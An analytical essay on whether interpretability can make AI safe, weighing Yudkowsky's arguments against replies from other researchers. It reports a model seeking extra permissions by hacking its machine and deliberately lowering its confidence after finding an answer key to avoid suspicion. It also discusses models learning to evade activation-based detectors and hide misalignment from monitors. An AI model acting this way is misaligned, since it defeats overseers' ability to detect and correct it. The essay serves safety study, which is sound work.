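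Capabilities grew quickly over the same period. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. This was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR estimated that the length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Interpretability has no comparable measure, so any claim about the size of the gap is partly subjective. But by spring 2025 a model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a programmer an hour, while a researcher needed several hours to explain part of how a smaller model had handled one short prompt.

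### Reading Claude Mythos

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to audit its strongest models. *The Story So Far* goes through the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model. These results are the best evidence that interpretability has become useful for work on the most capable models.

Anthropic built a probe to detect when Mythos recognized that it was being tested, which happened between 8% and 17% of the time, depending on the experiment. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern the probe detected, the model became modestly more likely to comply with harmful instructions, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Nobody could tell how much of the model's test recognition this had removed, so the researchers also had to write less obvious tests.

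In other cases, Mythos had tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When Anthropic blocked these features, the model became more aggressive. The features seem to have helped it identify the action as a bad idea. The researchers had found features that affected the model's behaviour and correctly identified what they represented, but they did not know what the model was using them for.

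A third tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. In one case, Mythos came across the answer key to a question while looking around its computer. According to the verbalizer, Mythos reasoned that too much confidence would "look suspicious" and that finding the key had been unintentional. Mythos then gave the right answer with low confidence, as the description suggested it would.

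Interpretability has made real progress since 2022, when Yudkowsky asked in lethality 25 whether a model was planning to kill us. The verbalizer gave a readable account of a much smaller deception in a frontier model, and the model's behaviour fitted that account.

It is less clear how often people can rely on such an account. A verbalizer can guess when it lacks the information, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a related tool called an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations. In a test where the other model was keeping a word secret, the oracle recovered only 21% of the words, though the best competing interpretability method recovered just 4%. A follow-up in August 2026 found that oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model, which someone auditing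 a suspicious model may not have.

Anthropic has also come closer to explaining how Claude reasons. The company's Jacobian lens finds, for any given word, the direction in the model's activations that most pushes it towards saying that word. When Claude is asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the concept "France" becomes active, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace it with "China", Claude answers "yuan". When they disrupt all the directions the lens finds, Claude can still do easy tasks but not hard ones.

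Anthropic's researchers compare this to the global workspace, a psychological theory in which the parts of the mind share important information through a central clearinghouse. The theory dates from the 1980s, so the comparison would probably not meet the terms of Yudkowsky's market either. But the finding shows the model using an intermediate step in its reasoning, which goes well beyond locating a stored fact. It is still far from complete, since only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation lies in the workspace, and the lens doesn't reach the rest.

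### Effort or difficulty

Patel had objected that far more work had gone into building GPT-4 than into interpreting it, so slow progress might only show that few people were trying. The available figures are rough. Yudkowsky and Soares guess in their supplement that, in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. *The Story So Far* says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after its first successes in 2023. Yudkowsky's proposed $10 billion in prizes would be at least a hundred times that amount, and $100 billion at least a thousand times.

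Yudkowsky had tried to get the field more money before the prizes. About a decade before the book, he and Soares told a major philanthropic foundation that if it could find a way to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, it absolutely should. They thought a funder could judge the results, and that established researchers could do the work without the foundation having to solve the problem of "giving money to weirdos". The foundation didn't spend the money. If they remember this correctly, Yudkowsky had exempted interpretability from his pessimism about funding long before he spoke to Patel.

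The same page puts the field somewhere between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be, which is also a guess, and a very wide one. If progress rose in direct proportion to money, the field would need at least 50 times its recent funding, which is a few billion dollars at most, and at most 5,000 times, which is somewhere from $50 billion to several hundred billion. Prizes of the size Yudkowsky suggested might then be enough. His own numbers are therefore compatible with Patel's objection, and he did want the world to try.

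The field's history gives Patel some further support, because effort quickly removed obstacles that were a matter of scale. In 2023, researchers were extracting features from a toy network of 512 neurons. By the following summer, they were doing it with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Much of this progress came from AI companies paying for the computing power and giving researchers access to the models.

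It's doubtful that more resources would solve the remaining problems. According to *The Story So Far*, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were finding different features in the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Building a bigger dictionary of features doesn't settle which team's features are right. The disappointed researchers at Google DeepMind also had far better access to large models than most academics, so a lack of resources is at most part of the explanation.

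The book's supplement makes a similar argument from biology. Biologists know more about the body than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists can't read out the position of every atom. The supplement concedes that biology is older and much better funded, but argues that the comparison also suggests interpretability is hard. This argument seems right but limited, since a young field with good data may just be slow to work out what to look for.

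AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and argues that the task may be impossible. A model can take up a terabyte, and researchers want an explanation detailed enough to be accurate but short enough for a person to grasp. Such an explanation may not exist, in which case even $100 billion wouldn't buy one. But this is mainly an argument against understanding the whole model. The verbalizer's account of the answer key was short and useful, though it left nearly everything else about Mythos unexplained.

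Yudkowsky's reaction to a late 2024 demonstration shows how he weighs such successes. Models at the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had collected data on what most strongly activated each position in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained a second AI to summarise the data in English. When they asked Llama which number was bigger, positions associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses became active. 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse number. When the researchers suppressed those positions, Llama gave the right answer.

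Yudkowsky strongly applauded researchers for directly debugging a language model's thought, which he had never seen anyone do before. But he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and here it had taken great ingenuity and months of research. He and Soares wrote that each new generation of models is so much more complex that it is hard to see interpretability ever catching up at the current pace.

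The pace may change, because AI can now do some of the work. Transluce used an AI to summarise more data than a person could have read, and verbalizers are themselves AI systems. If better models are also better interpreters, progress in capabilities adds to the effort going into interpretability. Patel's comparison of human effort left out this contribution. But a verbalizer is another black box and can't teach anyone how the model it describes works. The market's rules still allow AI to help. When one trader raised the opacity of the program making a discovery, someone replied in the comments that only its result needs to be "semantically transparent to us".

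## Would understanding a model be enough to make AI safe?

Yudkowsky expects that everyone would probably die even if interpretability caught up and researchers could easily read a model's plans. He gives his reasons in a few short paragraphs of *AGI Ruin*, and other alignment researchers answered them the same summer. Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022. In August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team followed with *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a collection of unattributed comments on most of Yudkowsky's list. They often agreed with an argument as stated but not about how much danger it implied.

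### Catching a dangerous model

In lethality 26, Yudkowsky imagines that people can see what is going on inside an AI while it is still too weak to kill them, and they find that it is planning to. DeepMind refuses to run it, but two years later Facebook AI Research destroys the world with its own system. Yudkowsky says that interpretability would then have resulted only in us "dying with more dignity". He adds that catching a medium-strength system plotting would not enable anyone to build a high-strength system that doesn't plot.

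The DeepMind team left four comments on this and mostly agreed in each. But one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's tone hid how "massively" our position would change if interpretability conclusively showed that an existing prototype was trying to kill us. The commenter expected that AI labs and the rest of the world would then start talking about the risk very differently. Another hoped to use interpretability to oversee a model during training, so that the plotting system never existed.

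Olah's idea of auditing models before deployment has a similar appeal. In Hubinger's account, an audit would give the builders a mulligan, or free second try, which responds directly to Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try. Yudkowsky in effect answers that a second try doesn't help builders who don't know what to do differently.

They might learn what to do differently, though. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant nobody can learn anything from experiments beforehand. A good detector would make those experiments much more informative. For example, researchers could train the same model in five ways and see which versions plot. At present they mostly have to judge by behaviour, and Yudkowsky warns in lethality 31 that a sufficiently aware AI can choose its behaviour to deceive them.

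Yudkowsky allows for experiments of this kind. In lethality 13 he says researchers could try to bring about the problems of superintelligence early, in weak systems. This would help to the extent that they foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them, and found solutions that still worked later. He thinks doing all this "sounds possibly kinda hard". Christiano replies that researchers can at least study deception in advance, and that if they solve it, they can then study the other problems.

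Lethality 26 is right that detecting a failure doesn't fix it. Its claim that detection would gain us only a little dignity is much less convincing, because researchers who can see a failure have a better chance of working out its cause. How much better depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, which a detector can't establish.

A discovery could also help by persuading people to stop, but Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* questions whether it would. Suppose a deception probe fires more often when researchers give a model a fake chance to escape. The essay argues that this result won't move decision-makers to do anything expensive, even if good theory and experiments support the method, because they will want to see the model do something bad that they can understand.

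If that is right, lethality 31 makes the problem worse, because a model that hides its aims well leaves evidence only in its activations, and people are likely to disregard that kind of evidence. Redwood Research suggests some ways around this. Researchers could use interpretability to find an input on which the model openly misbehaves, though if they search too hard they may be able to make any model look bad. Companies could commit in advance to act on a detector's result, perhaps in a legally binding contract. And if a model had already sabotaged some research, interpretability might help show whether it did so on purpose.

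### Whether a rival would go ahead

Even convincing evidence does little good if a rival developer ignores it. In lethality 4, Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He also complained that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety ran some of the large labs, citing Facebook AI Research.

Events in 2026 have tested this a little. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed him. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained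 limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

The heads of these companies are not the scoffers in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay. But a company can stop for eleven days without letting a rival overtake it, so the pause is weak evidence of what would happen over two years. OpenAI was also reacting to something a model had done, which fits Redwood Research's view of what moves people to act. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but The Next Web reported that Meta, Google, the US and China did not.

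The DeepMind team's comments on lethality 4 ranged from "unclear" to "mostly disagree". One member thought cooperation between Western labs was feasible and might be enough, at least to buy time. Christiano was more pessimistic, noting that countries have often failed to coordinate in this way even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

*Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, by a writer who is not an alignment researcher, argues that lethality 4 is probably wrong and cites Yudkowsky and Soares's own book against it. In the writer's view, building frontier models now takes the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people, so governments could prevent it for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter pointed out that lethality 4 already allows for a delay, because under it restraint by the powerful only postpones the danger unless hardware and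 software progress both stop everywhere.

The commenter is right about the text, but Yudkowsky's change of strategy still weakens lethality 26. In 2022 he saw almost no chance of a halt, so he thought catching a plotting model would change nothing. He now campaigns for an international halt, and few things would help that campaign more than catching a model planning to kill people.

### Training against the detector

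Developers who catch a model plotting will be tempted to train the plotting out of it. Yudkowsky warns in lethality 27 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Both results are rewarded in training because both stop the detector from being triggered.

Retraining models to pass a detector can hide the misalignment that remains, as an invented example shows. A company trains 1,000 models, and 100 of them are misaligned. Its detector flags 90 of these and no others. The company retrains the 90 until they all pass. Sixty become aligned, but the other 30 stay misaligned and learn to think in ways the detector can't flag. With the 10 it missed at the start, 40 misaligned models remain. Misalignment has fallen from 10% to 4%, but the detector now flags none of it, so the company can't tell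 which models are misaligned, or even whether any are.

If the company keeps the detector out of training and scraps the 90 models it flags, 910 models remain, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are misaligned. The company could train about 99 more by the same methods, scrap any the detector flags, and get back to roughly 1,000 models with the same rate of misalignment. The detector would still work on the next batch. Retraining the 90 flagged models would do as well only if all but about one became truly aligned.

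Matt MacDermott made the general argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). He imagines Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1 million to someone who speaks French, and who both test people by asking them to translate a sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street, and the first one who passes the test does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, which gives people a reason to beat the test, and a passer-by who speaks no French gets the answer from ChatGPT.

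The difference is less sharp in practice because developers look at how earlier models scored when choosing what to try next, so some pressure to beat the test remains. MacDermott accepts this but says experience in machine learning suggests it is a much smaller problem. Amodei's cycle of scanning and retraining carries this risk even if the retraining never uses the scan directly. Scrapping a frontier model is also very expensive, and no company has a thousand to choose from.

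*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that ordinary training already includes many rough measures of alignment. Some of these do more good when used in training and others when held back from it, so developers have to decide case by case.

A check also needs some aligned models to let through. If 990 of the 1,000 invented models were misaligned, a detector that caught nine in ten of them would flag 891. Of the 109 that passed, 99 would still be misaligned, or about 91%. Yudkowsky thinks current methods would produce a similar share of misaligned models, or a higher one. Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically different goals by default, though he finds it plausible enough to work on. Much of the disagreement about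 how useful a detector would be stems from this disagreement about how likely misalignment is. But even if 990 models were misaligned, flagging 891 of them would be a very strong warning, provided nobody simply trained the models until the detector stopped flagging them.

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that when training rewards language models for evading detectors that read their activations, they can learn to evade at least some of them. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers had disagreed about how much this danger would matter. One called it an important point to be careful about, and another wasn't sure how big a problem it would be in practice. A third thought Yudkowsky had written as though you would definitely get the deceptive model, and considered it unclear which kind you would get.

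Christiano objects that Yudkowsky finds a flaw in one way of doing something, such as using interpretability tools in training, and then gives up on the whole approach, even though future researchers can choose the details. For example, they might train against one detector and hold out several others. That could work, but they would need some reason to think that a model that had learned to fool the first detector hadn't also learned to fool the rest.

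Lethality 27 is therefore still a strong warning about one use of a detector, but it doesn't show that having a detector is pointless. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* accepts the argument and says that the heads of the leading labs seem to understand it too.

### Alien thoughts

A detector is no use if people can't recognise a bad thought when they see one. In lethality 33, Yudkowsky writes that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and that "it is utterly alien on a staggering scale". He already thought this of GPT-3, and said its contents were very likely too strange to translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers inside it.

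Olah has made a similar comparison in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, where he treats the strangeness as a reason to study the networks. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these networks do, everybody would rush to figure out how.

Researchers have found a good deal that is familiar inside language models. For example, Claude's answer changed when they swapped its features for Texas with those for California. Lethality 33's claim that nothing in a language model translates well into human thinking therefore looks badly exaggerated as a description of the models studied so far.

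This evidence is biased, however, because researchers can only label the features they recognise, and the rest remain unexplained. Someone who knows no Finnish can pick out the names of presidents and football clubs in a Finnish newspaper, and might think the language is easier than it is. A feature may also match a human concept on the examples people checked but mean something else in unusual situations, which matter most for safety.

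The evidence also doesn't show much about stronger systems. Today's language models learned largely from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they picked up human concepts. A system that learned more from trial and error could rely on them less. The DeepMind team members who commented on lethality 33 were split. One agreed with Yudkowsky about highly intelligent AI, two called the matter unclear, and one disagreed because they thought the natural abstraction hypothesis was likely to be true. This is the idea that very different minds will independently divide up the world in similar ways, so an AI and a person would both end up with something like the concept of a tree.

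Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident" here. AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting people, and may do science through explicit reasoning that human scientists could recognise. He also expects AI's speed and low cost to transform the world well before it understands much that people don't. If so, the first systems that can help with alignment, or do serious damage, may still be fairly readable. That would give people some time with powerful systems they could partly understand, but it wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who is most worried about what comes later.

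People who could read an AI's thoughts would still have to judge what they read. Yudkowsky argues in lethality 30 that an AI powerful enough to save the world must know things we don't, so we couldn't work out all the effects of its plan. One DeepMind researcher answered that checking a solution is easier than finding one, and Christiano says this is true of research in almost every field. They are probably right about much ordinary research, but a plan that relies on unfamiliar science is harder to check than a familiar kind of proof, and harder still if the AI wants to mislead the people checking it. Reading the AI's thoughts would help them detect deception more than it would help them check the science.

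### Helping to build stronger AI

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares took up Yudkowsky's reservation about publishing work like Olah's. He still supported interpretability and called it some of the best research that many people could work on step by step. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth.

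But Soares expected that to change if the research succeeded. He thought researchers who understood AI well enough to make a real difference to safety would start to stumble on serious capability improvements before their work saved anyone. He argued that they should stop publishing before then and share their findings only within a network of people from different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research, and he left the decision about interpretability to the researchers. He admitted that he had no good solution to the problem.

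Some people who replied thought he underestimated the downsides of secrecy. One compared interpretability tools to cars and open-source software, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small changes. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant anyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Another worried that if only the cautious researchers stopped publishing, people who assumed that more capable AI would align itself might end up leading the field.

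Others doubted that interpretability had done much for capabilities so far. One commenter knew of only two papers in which it had improved language models, both from the same lab. Most progress seemed to come from making models bigger and trying out changes to see what worked. But the commenter added that such experiments would cost more as models got more expensive, and researchers might turn to interpretability for ideas. This is compatible with Soares's argument, since he was predicting what would happen if interpretability succeeded and had said himself that it hadn't yet.

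People outside MIRI shared the worry. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) raised it and cited Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who had asked whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability work at all. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, went further. He argued that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give, whether or not people keep control of it. On this view, even if interpretability succeeded completely, people could still use a well-understood, obedient AI to do terrible things.

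Publishing an interpretability insight is risky during a race, when any lab can use it to train a stronger model within months. An enforced halt to large training runs would make the same insight much less dangerous and give researchers more time to use it for safety.
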